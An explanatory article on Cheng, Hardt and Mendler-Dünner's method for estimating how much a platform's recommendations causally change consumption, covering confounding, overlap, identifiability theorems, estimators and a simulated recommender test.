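# Celestine Mendler-Dünner on estimating the steerability of consumption without randomized control

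## What is being estimated, and why do platform records not show it directly?

The steerability of consumption is the average change in what people consume when a digital platform takes one action rather than another, for instance when it recommends more videos of a certain kind. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked under what conditions someone outside the platform can work it out from ordinary records, without running an experiment.

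The running example is an auditor of a video platform such as YouTube or Twitch. For each user and week, the auditor knows how many hours the user watched in each category of video, such as cooking or sport, and how many videos from that category the platform recommended. The auditor may also have other measurements, such as the platform's revenue per category. The auditor wants to know how many hours of viewing the recommendations cause. Viewing hours and recommendations usually rise and fall together, so people who get many cooking recommendations watch a lot of cooking. But the platform recommends cooking to them because they watch it, so this correlation doesn't measure the effect of the recommendations.

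### The authors and the versions of the paper

Gary Cheng, from Stanford's electrical engineering department, did the work during an internship at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Moritz Hardt is a director there and was previously an associate professor at Berkeley, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Moritz Hardt, Ph.D*. Celestine Mendler-Dünner was among the first principal investigators of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute launched in 2023, where she led the Algorithms and Society group. In September 2026 she left for ETH Zurich to become an associate professor of artificial intelligence, an appointment listed in the ETH Board's *18 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2025). She remains a fellow of the ELLIS Institute for another year.

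The work appeared in three versions with the same main title, *Causal Inference out of Control*. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduced the term "the steerability of consumption" in the first version, presented in 2022 at a workshop on causality and dynamical systems at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In a 2023 preprint, they applied the term well beyond recommendations, to cases such as the effect of a price on demand and the effect of the American central bank's interest rate on inflation. For the 2024 ICML conference version, they focused on digital platforms and changed the subtitle to "Estimating Performativity without Treatment Randomization".

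Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, brought the notion into machine learning, where theorists had mostly assumed that a model has no effect on the source of its data. In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it was meant to describe. Their modern examples show that a prediction can make its outcome more or less likely. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. A platform can therefore improve its predictions either by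 learning what people already want or by steering them towards something else. The auditor is trying to measure this steering, which is also the basis of performative power, a measure of how far a platform could move its users.

### The quantity

Write $x_t$ for consumption in week $t$, together with any other measured quantities to which the platform reacts, and $u_t$ for the platform's action in that week. In the example $u_t$ is a list of numbers, one per category, giving how many videos of that category the platform recommended to the user. Let $m(u)$ be the average consumption that would follow if last week's action were set to $u$:

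$$m(u) = \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid do(u_{t-1}=u)].$$

The steerability of moving the action from $u$ to $u'$ is the difference between two such averages:

$$S(u,u') = m(u') - m(u).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention. The expression $do(u_{t-1}=u')$ means that someone sets last week's action to $u'$ for every user, whatever the algorithm would have chosen, and leaves everything that happened earlier unchanged. The ordinary conditional average $\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid u_{t-1}=u']$ instead covers only the users who happened to get $u'$. An auditor can calculate this conditional average directly from the records, but the average under the intervention describes a situation that may never have occurred.

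A positive value means that people consume more under $u'$ than under $u$. This follows the order of subtraction in the 2023 preprint. In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues renamed the quantity the performative effect and reversed the subtraction in its definition, although their formula for the linear case keeps the earlier order. Apart from the sign, steerability and the performative effect are the same.

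Steerability is an average across users, and it covers a single time step. If twenty extra cooking recommendations lead half the users to watch two hours more and annoy the other half into watching two hours less, steerability is zero. The model that Cheng and colleagues adopt excludes this case because in it every user responds alike, but users of a real platform might not. Steerability also leaves out effects that build up over time. If a nudge towards cooking this week leads to more viewing next week, which leads the algorithm to recommend still more cooking the week after, only next week's viewing counts towards $S(u,u')$. Steerability can therefore be small even if people's habits drift a lot over a year, and an auditor worried about such drift would need to know more than this one quantity.

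### Confounding by the platform's own algorithm

A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome, which here are the platform's recommendations and this week's viewing. Last week's viewing is a confounder because it influences this week's viewing directly, through people's lasting tastes, and also influences the recommendations, which the algorithm is designed to base on past viewing. The correlation between recommendations and viewing therefore combines the effect of the recommendations with the direct effect of past viewing.

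An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 2,000 users, half watched ten hours of cooking last week and half watched one hour. The platform then gave each user either many cooking recommendations or few. The table lists the number of users in each group and the average number of hours they watched this week.

| Cooking watched last week | Many recommendations | Few recommendations |
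|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | 900 users, 9 hours | 100 users, 8 hours |
| One hour | 100 users, 2 hours | 900 users, 1 hour |

Within each row, users with many recommendations watch one hour more than users with few. Suppose this hour is the true effect of the extra recommendations. An auditor who ignores the rows and compares the columns gets 8.3 hours for users with many recommendations and 1.7 for users with few, a difference of 6.6 hours. Most of that difference comes from enthusiasm for cooking that users already had. The error could also go the other way. If a platform recommended cooking mainly to people who were losing interest in it, comparing the columns would make the recommendations look useless or even harmful. A larger sample would not help, since ten million users in the same proportions would give the same 6.6 hours.

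The cleanest remedy is to choose the action at random, as companies do in A/B tests. If the platform had flipped a coin to decide who got many recommendations, the two columns would contain equal numbers of enthusiasts, and the unadjusted difference between the columns would be one hour. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) takes this approach, intervening on the predictions themselves to break their dependence on people's characteristics.

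Cheng and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on randomized experiments. Experiments on users can be ethically fraught. As an example, they cite the 2014 "emotional contagion" study, in which researchers changed what Facebook users saw in their feeds, and the journal editors' expression of concern about it. Experiments can also be technically difficult or too expensive. Outside platforms, the objection is sometimes legal. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that a lender that randomized its credit predictions would in effect be setting interest rates at random, which regulation does not permit.

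For the auditor, though, the decisive reason is access. Platforms run experiments despite the ethical concerns and the cost, and Cheng and colleagues call A/B tests standard in the industry in the 2023 preprint. But a regulator or an academic usually cannot change what the algorithm does. There are partial ways around this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to randomize the position of search results without controlling the search engine. This works for what is currently visible on a user's screen, but it cannot be applied to past records.

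### Adjustment, and the condition it needs

Without an experiment, the standard remedy is to compare like with like. Let $z$ stand for the confounders, here everything in the past that influences both the recommendations and later viewing. If $z$ is complete enough, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid do(u_{t-1}=u)] = \int \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid u_{t-1}=u,\, z]\; p(z)\, dz.$$

This is the adjustment formula. It groups users with the same past, averages the viewing of those in each group who got the action $u$, and then averages these group figures, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. This weighting removes the bias. In the table, enthusiasts are 90 per cent of the users with many recommendations but only half of all users, so the formula gives them a weight of one half. The result for many recommendations is half of 9 plus half of 2, or 5.5 hours. For few, it is half of 8 plus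 half of 1, or 4.5 hours. The difference, one hour, is the true effect.

The calculation needed a figure in every cell of the table. Overlap guarantees this by requiring that every action have a positive chance of occurring at each value of the confounders that occurs, that is, $p(u \mid z) > 0$ for all $u$. Some enthusiasts must get few cooking recommendations, and some people with little interest in cooking must get many.

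A trained model that computes recommendations from past viewing need not produce such cases. Suppose everyone who watched ten hours gets many recommendations and everyone who watched one hour gets few. Two of the four cells are then empty, leaving a group that went on to watch 9 hours and a group that went on to watch 1. Recommendations might cause the whole difference, so that anyone who gets many of them watches 9 hours, or they might have no effect, and the people who had watched ten hours would have watched 9 more anyway. The records fit both explanations and everything in between. In causal inference, such an effect is called not identifiable, which means that the distribution of the observed data does not determine it uniquely, however many observations there are.

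Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved a general version of this for predictions that affect outcomes. If a fixed function of people's features determines the prediction, and researchers know nothing more about how the features and the prediction affect the outcome, no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the direct effect of the features. They compare the problem to a regression on two perfectly correlated variables. Suppose a platform recommends two cooking videos for each hour watched last week, and this week's viewing is 0.9 times last week's. If viewing depends on last week's hours with weight $a$ and on the number of recommendations with weight $b$, researchers can learn from the data only that $a + 2b = 0.9$. Recommendations may have no effect ($b = 0$), or each recommended video may add 24 minutes of viewing ($b = 0.4$).

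Real systems may be less rigid, since a company can add randomness to its predictions for privacy or fairness, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note. This would restore some overlap, but an outsider cannot count on it, and a little randomness helps only a little. If one enthusiast in the thousand got few recommendations, overlap would technically hold, but the adjustment formula would give that one person's week the weight of half the population.

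### Why a long history makes it worse

So far $z$ has been a single number with two values. People use a platform for months or years, though, and in principle any earlier week can affect both what the algorithm recommends and what the user watches. A cautious auditor would therefore put the whole history into $z$, but the number of possible histories multiplies with each week. With one category and only two levels of viewing, ten weeks give 1,024 possible histories, and each one that occurs must occur with every action.

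In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues counted such gaps in a different market, avocado sales in the United States, with price as the action and past demand as the confounder. They sorted price and demand into two levels each, high and low. When the history was one period long, both price levels occurred after each level of demand. When it was nine periods long, the data contained 145 different histories, and the price was never high after 73 of them. More data might fill some of these gaps, unlike the ones that a fixed rule creates.

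A deeper difficulty does not depend on the size of the sample. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied a stricter form of overlap that many statistical methods need, in which everyone's chance of receiving each of two treatments stays above some fixed minimum. They showed that this limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ on average across all the measured characteristics, and that the limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. With a long list of characteristics that are not too strongly correlated, the two groups must be almost alike on most of them. On the video platform, users with many cooking recommendations and users with few would need to have had nearly the same past in most respects, but a personalized recommender is meant to treat people with different pasts differently.

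The auditor's two requirements therefore conflict. As Peng Ding, one of D'Amour's co-authors, explains in his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), adding covariates usually makes it more believable that no confounder is missing, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, and so makes overlap less believable. Dropping most of the history would restore some overlap but could also bring back the confounding. Cheng and colleagues address this conflict by modelling viewing and recommendations week by week. In their model, the latest week's consumption is the only confounder that needs adjustment, and ordinary fluctuations in what people watch provide the variation in recommendations that the algorithm does not produce on its own.

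## When do natural fluctuations in consumption reveal the platform's effect?

Cheng and colleagues describe the weekly exchange between a user and a platform with two equations:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1}).$$

On the video platform, $f$ gives the viewing that carries over from last week because people keep their interests, plus the effect of other recorded influences, such as a competitor's success at drawing viewers away. The function $g$ gives the viewing that last week's recommendations cause, and $\xi_t$ is everything else that moves viewing this week. The function $h$ turns the latest viewing figures into recommendations, and $r$ carries over part of last week's recommendations, which keeps the algorithm from overreacting to one unusual week.

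Because the influences on viewing add up, changing last week's action from $u$ to $u'$ changes average viewing by $g(u') - g(u)$, whatever the user watched before. This difference is the steerability, and it is the same every week. In the 2023 preprint, Cheng and colleagues say that they chose the additive form for simplicity and that their non-linear results extend beyond it.

The equation for $u_t$ contains no randomness. This week's viewing and last week's recommendations together determine this week's recommendations exactly.

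### Why the latest week is enough to adjust for

Let $T$ be the week whose viewing the auditor wants to explain. Anything that happened before week $T-1$ can affect $x_T$ only through $x_{T-1}$ or $u_{T-1}$. For example, the recommendations of week $T-2$ influence $u_{T-1}$ through the platform's memory and $x_{T-1}$ through the user's response. Among users with the same $x_{T-1}$, those recommendations can affect $x_T$ only through $u_{T-1}$, whose effect the auditor wants to measure. The adjustment formula therefore works with $x_{T-1}$ as the only confounder, provided $\xi_T$ is unrelated to both $x_{T-1}$ and $u_{T-1}$.

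It is just as important that the auditor not adjust for $u_{T-2}$. Adjusting for both $x_{T-1}$ and $u_{T-2}$ would also remove the confounding, but together they determine $u_{T-1}$, so overlap would fail because users with the same values of both would all have the same recommendation. If the auditor adjusts for $x_{T-1}$ alone, users with the same viewing can still have different recommendations, because those also depend on $u_{T-2}$.

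### Two shocks and a platform with memory

Substituting the platform's equation into itself shows where these differences come from:

$$u_{T-1} = h(x_{T-1}) + r\big(h(x_{T-2}) + r(u_{T-3})\big).$$

With $x_{T-1}$ held fixed, viewing in week $T-2$ can still change the platform action $u_{T-1}$ through $r$. Cheng and colleagues call the platform action responsive if it can be moved to any value in this way. Formally, for every constant $c$, the function $y \mapsto r(h(y)+c)$ must be continuously differentiable and reach every possible action, and its matrix of derivatives must have the highest rank its dimensions allow. The rank condition rules out points where the platform stops reacting. On the video platform, this condition could mean that more viewing in a category always leads to more recommendations in that category. The platform must also react to at least as many measured quantities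 as there are categories of recommendation, which Cheng and colleagues expect to be the usual case.

The other ingredient is a consumption shock. Week $t$ has one if $\xi_t$ has a positive probability density at every value, so that viewing can jump by any amount in either direction. Cheng and colleagues expect such jumps to come from surprising news, economic shocks and new trends. Their example in the preprint is a rise in Bitcoin's price that leads many users to watch videos about cryptocurrency.

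Theorem 1 shows that if the platform action is responsive and there are consumption shocks in weeks $T-2$ and $T-1$, the distribution of $(x_{T-1}, u_{T-1}, x_T)$ identifies $S(u,u')$ for every pair of actions. The shock in week $T-2$ changes viewing, the platform changes its recommendations in response, and its memory carries part of that change into $u_{T-1}$. Without a second shock, it might be possible to infer what happened in week $T-2$ from $x_{T-1}$, and users with the same $x_{T-1}$ would again have the same recommendations. The shock in week $T-1$ prevents this because any level of viewing can then follow any other. The model therefore implies overlap, which a standard analysis would have to assume.

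### A numerical example

Take a single category, and measure viewing and recommendations as deviations from an ordinary week, so that zero is normal. Suppose that

$$x_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + 0.3u_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = 0.8x_t + 0.5u_{t-1}.$$

The auditor does not know these coefficients and wants to find the 0.3. Anna and Ben both start from zero. Anna has a surge of interest in week 1 and Ben has one in week 2. Neither has a shock in week 3.

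| | Shock in week 1 | Shock in week 2 | Viewing in week 2 | Recommendations in week 2 | Viewing in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

Both watch the same amount in week 2, but Anna gets 0.4 more recommendations because the platform raised hers by 0.8 in week 1 and half of that increase carried over. She then watches 0.12 more than Ben in week 3, or $0.12/0.4 = 0.3$ more per extra recommendation. If week 3 had shocks too, individual users would vary around these figures, but the averages for many users like Anna and many like Ben would still differ by 0.12 as long as the new shocks had the same average in both groups.

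If the platform instead has no memory, so that $u_t = 0.8x_t$, Anna and Ben both get recommendations of 0.8 in week 2 and both watch 0.74 in week 3. Recommendations and viewing are perfectly correlated, as in the earlier example of two videos for each hour watched. From the records, we can learn only that $a + 0.8b = 0.74$, where $a$ is the weight on last week's viewing and $b$ the weight on recommendations. Further shocks would not help us separate the two weights.

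Control engineers knew this problem from industrial processes run by automatic regulators. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, gave an example in which the regulator sets the input to a fixed multiple of the output. Different pairs of values for the two unknown coefficients then fit the data equally well, even if the regulator's setting is known. Switching the regulator between two settings makes it possible to determine both coefficients. If the platform above went from 0.8 to 0.4, the auditor would also learn that $a + 0.4b = 0.62$, and the two equations together give $b = 0.3$.

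Memory in the controller is another known remedy. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, proved for linear systems with several inputs and outputs that noise alone is enough to identify the system if the controller is sufficiently complex relative to the model. Shardt and Huang, in *Conditions for Identifiability Using Routine Operating Data for a First-Order ARX Process*, quote a simple version of this condition: for a process that depends only on the previous step, it is met if the controller has one step of memory but not if it has none. Even with the condition met, the estimates in one of their simulations failed at a particular value of the process's own coefficient, where terms in the combined equations cancelled. Theorem 1 uses the same source of variation without assuming that the system is linear, but it requires much stronger shocks.

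### How one shock can fail

Suppose that only week $T-1$ has a shock, and that $x_{T-2}$ and $u_{T-2}$ are zero for every user. If $r(0)=0$, the memory contributes nothing and $u_{T-1} = h(x_{T-1})$. Now choose any function $\Delta$ of the action, and replace $f$ and $g$ with

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \Delta(h(x)), \qquad \hat g(u) = g(u) - \Delta(u).$$

When $u = h(x)$, the two changes cancel, so the sum $f(x)+g(u)$ stays the same. Both versions produce identical data, but their steerability differs by $\Delta(u') - \Delta(u)$. Choosing $\Delta = g$ gives a version in which recommendations have no effect.

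This argument depends on everyone having the same starting point. If users received different recommendations before week $T-2$, those differences can substitute for the missing shock. In their 2023 preprint, Cheng and colleagues claimed that for every choice of $f$, $g$, $h$ and $r$ there is some starting distribution for which fewer than two shocks are not enough. In their 2024 theorem, they claim this only for some choice of memory function and starting distribution. Two shocks are therefore sufficient but not always necessary, although the introduction to the 2024 paper still calls the conditions "necessary and sufficient".

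The 2024 proof has a gap as well. It also considers a shock in week $T-2$ with none in week $T-1$, but it omits the memory term from $u_{T-1}$ in deriving $x_T$. The conclusion still holds in a linear system with one category that starts from zero, because viewing and recommendations in week $T-1$ are then both fixed multiples of the single shock and so are perfectly correlated.

### Longer records in place of a second shock

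With longer records, an auditor of a linear system can manage with one shock. Cheng and colleagues write the linear model as

$$x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = Cx_t + Du_{t-1},$$

where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices and steerability is $B(u'-u)$. The auditor observes a rollout of length $K$, that is, viewing and recommendations in the $K$ weeks before $T$, plus viewing in week $T$.

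Suppose Anna, in the numerical example, has a shock of 1 in week 1 and none afterwards. Her viewing is 1, 0.74, and then 0.6676, and her recommendations are 0.8 and then 0.992. The first transition gives $a + 0.8b = 0.74$ and the second gives $0.74a + 0.992b = 0.6676$. The only solution is $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$. An auditor who saw only the last transition would have one equation for two unknowns.

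Theorem 2 generalizes this. Let there be a shock in week $T-K$. If $K=1$, some starting distribution makes steerability unidentifiable, whatever the four matrices are. If $K \ge 2$, steerability is identifiable when the matrix

$$[DC,\; D^2C,\; \dots,\; D^{K-1}C]$$

has full row rank. Its blocks describe how a change in viewing affects recommendations after one week in the platform's memory, after two weeks, and so on. Full row rank means that these delayed effects can together move the recommendations in every direction. The condition is also necessary if the system starts from zero and has no further shocks. It resembles the control engineer's test of whether inputs can steer a system to any state, with the roles reversed, because here the users' consumption steers the platform.

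Extra weeks help when the platform's immediate response to viewing doesn't vary recommendations independently across categories. Suppose it raises cooking and sport recommendations by equal amounts whenever total viewing rises, then keeps half of the cooking increase each week but only a fifth of the sport increase. After one week the remaining increases are in the ratio 5 to 2, so $DC$ covers a single direction and $K=2$ fails. After two weeks the ratio is 25 to 4, which adds a second direction, so $K=3$ is enough. But if the platform carries over nothing from week to week in even one category, the condition fails for any $K$, because every block begins with $D$.

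The shock in Theorem 2 can also be much weaker than in Theorem 1. It has to vary in every direction, but it need not take every value. However, Theorem 2 assumes linearity, which Cheng and colleagues call "a strong assumption" and defend by pointing to its success as an approximation in control theory.

### Trends, hidden signals and habits

Both theorems initially assume that shocks in different weeks are independent, but real trends often last. Suppose that, on average, half of each shock persists into the following week. In week 3, Anna's viewing then rises by 0.13 to 0.99, and Ben's rises by 0.5 to 1.24. The auditor would divide the difference in viewing, −0.25, by 0.4 and conclude that each recommendation reduces viewing by 0.625. The estimate has the wrong sign because, when two users watched the same amount last week, the one with more recommendations had her surge earlier, so it has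 had more time to fade.

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues weaken the independence condition for Theorem 1, requiring only that the average of $\xi_T$ not depend on $x_{T-1}$ or $u_{T-1}$. Earlier shocks may be related to one another, but a trend that continues into week $T$ still violates the condition. Their proof of Theorem 2 needs full independence. In the preprint, they advise auditors to choose $T$ just after a shock such as an unexpected news event. This is good advice if the event is brief, but not if it holds people's attention for a month, unless the auditor can measure the trend and include it in $x_t$.

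Signals that the platform uses but the auditor does not record cause a similar problem. A user who searches for recipes may get more cooking recommendations, but would also have watched more cooking without them. The model allows $x_t$ to include many measurements, and the preprint suggests click-through rates, advertiser numbers and competitors' performance, but a platform knows far more about its users than an outsider does. The model offers a partial check, because $x_{T-1}$ and $u_{T-2}$ should determine $u_{T-1}$. If users match on both and still get different recommendations, something else is involved. It could be randomization, which helps the auditor, or a signal that predicts viewing, which biases the estimate, and the records alone may not show which.

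Long-lived habits can violate the Markovian assumption that each step depends only on the one before. The method compares users whose recommendations differ because of week $T-2$, so it attributes to recommendations anything else that lasts from week $T-2$ to week $T$. If viewing two weeks ago also directly raised this week's viewing, with a weight of just 0.1, Anna would watch 0.96 in week 3 and Ben 0.74. The estimate would then be 0.55, nearly double the true value.

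Cheng and colleagues reply that few influences on consumption reach far back, and that $x_t$ can include those that do, for example by recording the share of a user's clicks that goes to each category. This weakens the confounding objection but makes Theorem 1 harder to apply, because the theorem needs a shock to every quantity in $x_t$. A running share of past clicks changes only when the clicks do, and a permanent taste does not change at all. Shocks from earlier weeks might still make the effect identifiable, but the theorem does not cover that case. Cheng and colleagues also use simulations to argue that a slightly wrong Markovian model can be better than adjusting for a long history.

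### Limits on hours and recommendations

Weekly viewing time must lie between 0 and 168 hours, so shocks to it cannot take every value. Many users also watch none of a given category, which produces a spike at zero where the theorem assumes a smooth density. Recommendations are also constrained. If the platform always shows 100 videos, the category counts must add up to 100, so an extra cooking video displaces one from another category.

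Taken literally, then, the video example does not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1. This may matter little for many audits. Theorem 1 covers the effect of every conceivable action, but an auditor who wants to compare ten cooking recommendations with twenty needs only enough users who received each number, at every level of past viewing, and can check the records for them. For actions outside the observed range, the auditor has to assume a shape for $g$, such as a straight line.

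### Retraining and the platform's memory

Cheng and colleagues support the platform's side of the Markovian assumption by pointing to constant retraining. Companies update their models on fresh data, daily or even hourly according to the preprint, so current recommendations should depend mainly on the recent past. The researchers add that standard recommendation models, such as contextual bandits, rest on the same assumption.

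This defence is in tension with the need for memory, which Cheng and colleagues do not discuss. Their own example of a responsive platform makes the problem visible. A system decides how many ads to show a user, and $x_t$ is the number of ads the user clicked. After each period it takes one gradient-descent step, a small correction to its weights that reduces the squared gap between predicted and actual clicks. Apart from the units in which one counts ads, the result is

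$$u_t = (1-k)\,u_{t-1} + k\,x_t, \qquad k = \alpha\gamma^2\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ the estimated click rate and $v$ a fixed list of the user's features. At $k=0$ the system ignores new data. At $k=1$ it refits completely to the latest observation and forgets everything earlier. In both cases the platform action is not responsive.

Between those extremes, a change in $x_{T-2}$ changes $u_{T-1}$ by $k(1-k)$ times that amount. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $k$ is one half and falls to about 0.05 when $k$ is 0.95. A platform that refits almost completely therefore meets the formal condition but gives the auditor very little variation.

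Adjusting for $x_{T-1}$ alone requires that users' viewing depend on nothing older than last week's viewing and recommendations. The platform may use any amount of history, provided that any other signals it uses do not also predict the next shock to viewing. The important choice in retraining is therefore which data to use. A model retrained every day on the past six months of viewing can still give different recommendations to two users who watched the same amount last week. If the model is instead refit every day to the past few days, its recommendations in weekly records depend on almost nothing older than last week.

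## How is the effect computed, and how well did the method do in tests?

Cheng and colleagues give two ways to compute steerability from a limited number of records. The adjustment estimator averages viewing among similar users and doesn't assume their response has a particular shape. The two-stage regression assumes a linear system and needs one more week of data.

### Averaging within cells

The adjustment estimator repeats the calculation from the cooking table, with last week's viewing as the only confounder. The hats mark averages and shares from the auditor's sample:

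$$\hat m(u)=\sum_x \hat{\mathbb{E}}[x_t\mid u_{t-1}=u,\;x_{t-1}=x]\;\hat P(x_{t-1}=x).$$

A single empty cell for the action $u$ leaves $\hat m(u)$ undefined.

Because viewing hours are continuous, the auditor has to group them. In a group covering five to ten hours, people near ten hours get more recommendations than people near five and would have watched more anyway, so some confounding remains. Narrower groups reduce the confounding but contain fewer users.

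Cheng and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the groups narrow, provided every cell keeps enough users. Suppose there are ten groups of past viewing, viewing within a cell has a standard deviation of two hours, and the auditor wants the cell averages to be within half an hour of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Their condition then requires about 214 users in every cell, or 2,140 per action if users are spread evenly. Halving the permitted error quadruples these numbers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer users might be enough.

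### The two-stage regression

For the linear model, number the weeks 1, 2 and 3. The auditor runs three regressions:

1. Regress week 1's recommendations on week 1's viewing. The slope $\hat C$ estimates the platform's immediate response to viewing.
2. Regress week 2's viewing on week 1's viewing. The slope $\hat H$ estimates $H = A + BC$, which combines users' own persistence with the effect of the recommendations that their viewing triggered.
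3. Regress $x_3 - \hat H x_2$ on $u_2 - \hat C x_2$. The slope $\hat B$ estimates the effect of recommendations.

The third step works because subtracting $BCx_2$ from both sides of the equation for $x_3$ gives

$$x_3 - Hx_2 = B(u_2 - Cx_2) + \xi_3.$$

The bracket on the right equals $Du_1$, the part of week 2's recommendations that comes from the platform's memory. In the example of Anna and Ben, $C = 0.8$ and $H = 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. Anna's recommendations exceed the immediate response by $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and her viewing exceeds the predicted value by $0.86 - 0.74 = 0.12$. Both differences are zero for Ben. The slope is $0.12/0.4 = 0.3$, the true effect.

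This calculation used the true value of $H$, which an auditor has to estimate. With only these two users, $\hat H$ would be 1, because the regression would wrongly count Anna's second shock of 0.26 as persistence. The final estimate would then be −0.35. With many users, such chance correlations between the shocks of weeks 1 and 2 average out.

Theorem 3 gives the rate at which they do. It assumes a linear system that starts at zero, no shock in week 3, and a platform whose memory carries variation into every direction of its action ($DC$ has full row rank). It also assumes that $H$ is at most $\rho$ times as large as the weakest response in $DC$. With $n$ users, $d$ measured quantities and $p$ categories of recommendation, the bound is

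$$\frac{1}{pd}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat B-B\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_2^2\,\rho^2\,\kappa^2\,\tau}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_2^2$ is the size of week 2's shocks, $\kappa$ measures how uneven the responses in $DC$ are, and $\tau$ is large when week 1's shocks are small or lopsided. The average is over samples in which week 1's viewing varies in every direction. The mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, as in ordinary linear regression.

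In the numerical example, with normally distributed shocks of equal size, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.06 with 1,000 users, against a true effect of 0.3. If the platform carried over 5 per cent of its previous recommendations instead of 50, the error would be ten times as large, and the auditor would need a hundred times as many users to reduce it to 0.06 again.

The assumption that week 3 has no shock is odd. In the 2023 preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they made it for simplicity and could extend the analysis. But without that shock, an ordinary regression of $x_3$ on $x_2$ and $u_2$ has no error. Anna's and Ben's records give $a + 1.2b = 0.86$ and $a + 0.8b = 0.74$, so $b = 0.3$. If week 3 has a shock of the same size as the others, the two regressions are about equally accurate in this example, with a typical error near 0.10 for 1,000 users. Theorem 3 therefore gives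 no reason to prefer the two-stage version.

Starting at zero matters less, because with other starting points $\hat C$ and $\hat H$ may converge to the wrong values, but their errors offset each other and $\hat B$ still approaches $B$ in large samples. The published proof drops a term of order $1/n^2$, so the bound is slightly too small. In the example with 1,000 users, the correction is below one per cent.

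The two-stage regression can always be computed, even without overlap. Cheng and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can mislead an auditor. If the platform has no memory, $u_2 - \hat C x_2$ is zero for everyone, so every value of $B$ fits equally well. Small recording errors would then be enough to produce an estimate that looks definite. With the adjustment estimator, the auditor would at least see the empty cells.

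More weeks of shocks can help. In a simulation with 100 measured quantities and 100 actions, Cheng and colleagues let the platform react to viewing in only 80 independent directions. Starting from zero, some combinations of viewing and recommendations still had no variation after two weeks of shocks. After a third week, every combination varied, and the variation kept growing through week six, the last week they show.

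### A simulated recommender

The main test in the 2024 paper uses RecLab, a simulator that Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* to compare eleven recommendation algorithms in six artificial environments. Cheng and colleagues created 1,000 items, 2,000 users and four topics. Each user has a fixed liking for each topic and rates a recommended item at that value plus a little noise, on a scale from 1 to 5. If one of the last three recommendations was on the same topic, the user is in an "echo chamber" and the rating rises by one point. In the original simulator, repetition bored users and lowered their ratings.

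One recommender chooses items at random. The other, EASE, is a linear model that learns from past ratings. Cheng and colleagues ran EASE for 100 rounds and then either froze it or let it keep learning. They followed a single user for 751 steps and estimated what the user's mean rating would be if the platform recommended topic 1, the user's favourite. The table shows the results when they adjusted for the last one, two or three ratings.

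| Recommender | One rating | Two ratings | Three ratings | Probability in empty cells with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.58 | 4.56 | undefined | 4.1% |
| EASE, frozen | 4.65 | 4.66 | undefined | 5.2% |
| EASE, learning | 4.68 | 4.69 | undefined | 6.6% |

The user's memory is three steps long, so the correct history would include three ratings, but 751 steps provided too little data to use that much history. Even with two ratings, there was often too little data to estimate the effect of the other topics. Cheng and colleagues take the agreement between the first two columns as a sign that the Markovian assumption does not harm accuracy. This is weak evidence because both columns leave out part of the relevant history.

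To compare the results with a known answer, the researchers filled empty cells with the user's overall average rating and bootstrapped the estimates using 40 random resamples of the data. Adjusting for one rating gave an estimate of 4.61 for the random recommender (reference 4.65) and 4.74 for the learning version of EASE (reference 4.76). The gap was larger for the frozen version. With longer histories, the filled-in averages lowered the estimates, which recovered as the number of steps increased.

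Without bootstrapping, the estimate for EASE at the same number of steps was 4.68, which is 0.08 from the reference instead of 0.02, so these small gaps are less impressive than they look.

The references are also uncertain. For the random recommender, the chance that topic 1 appeared in the last three recommendations is $1-(3/4)^3 = 0.58$. Adding 0.58 to the user's liking of 4.076 gives 4.65. But the full one-point bonus would lift the rating to 5.08, above the scale's maximum of five. RecLab's released code adjusts for recent topics first and then caps the rating at five. If Cheng and colleagues kept that order, the bonus adds only about 0.92, and the random reference falls to about 4.61, which matches the estimate. The EASE reference falls to about 4.71, which makes its estimate too high instead of too low.

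The EASE reference also includes the wrong figure. Cheng and colleagues added the share of all steps that the user spent in an echo chamber on any topic, about 68 per cent, instead of the chance that topic 1 in particular appeared recently. If EASE chose topic 1 independently 57 per cent of the time and divided the rest equally among the other topics, the user would be in an echo chamber in 68 per cent of steps, but topic 1 would have appeared recently in 92 per cent of them. The reference would then be about 4.93 even with the ceiling. EASE may not have behaved like this, but a match to within 0.02 means little when the reference could be off by much more.

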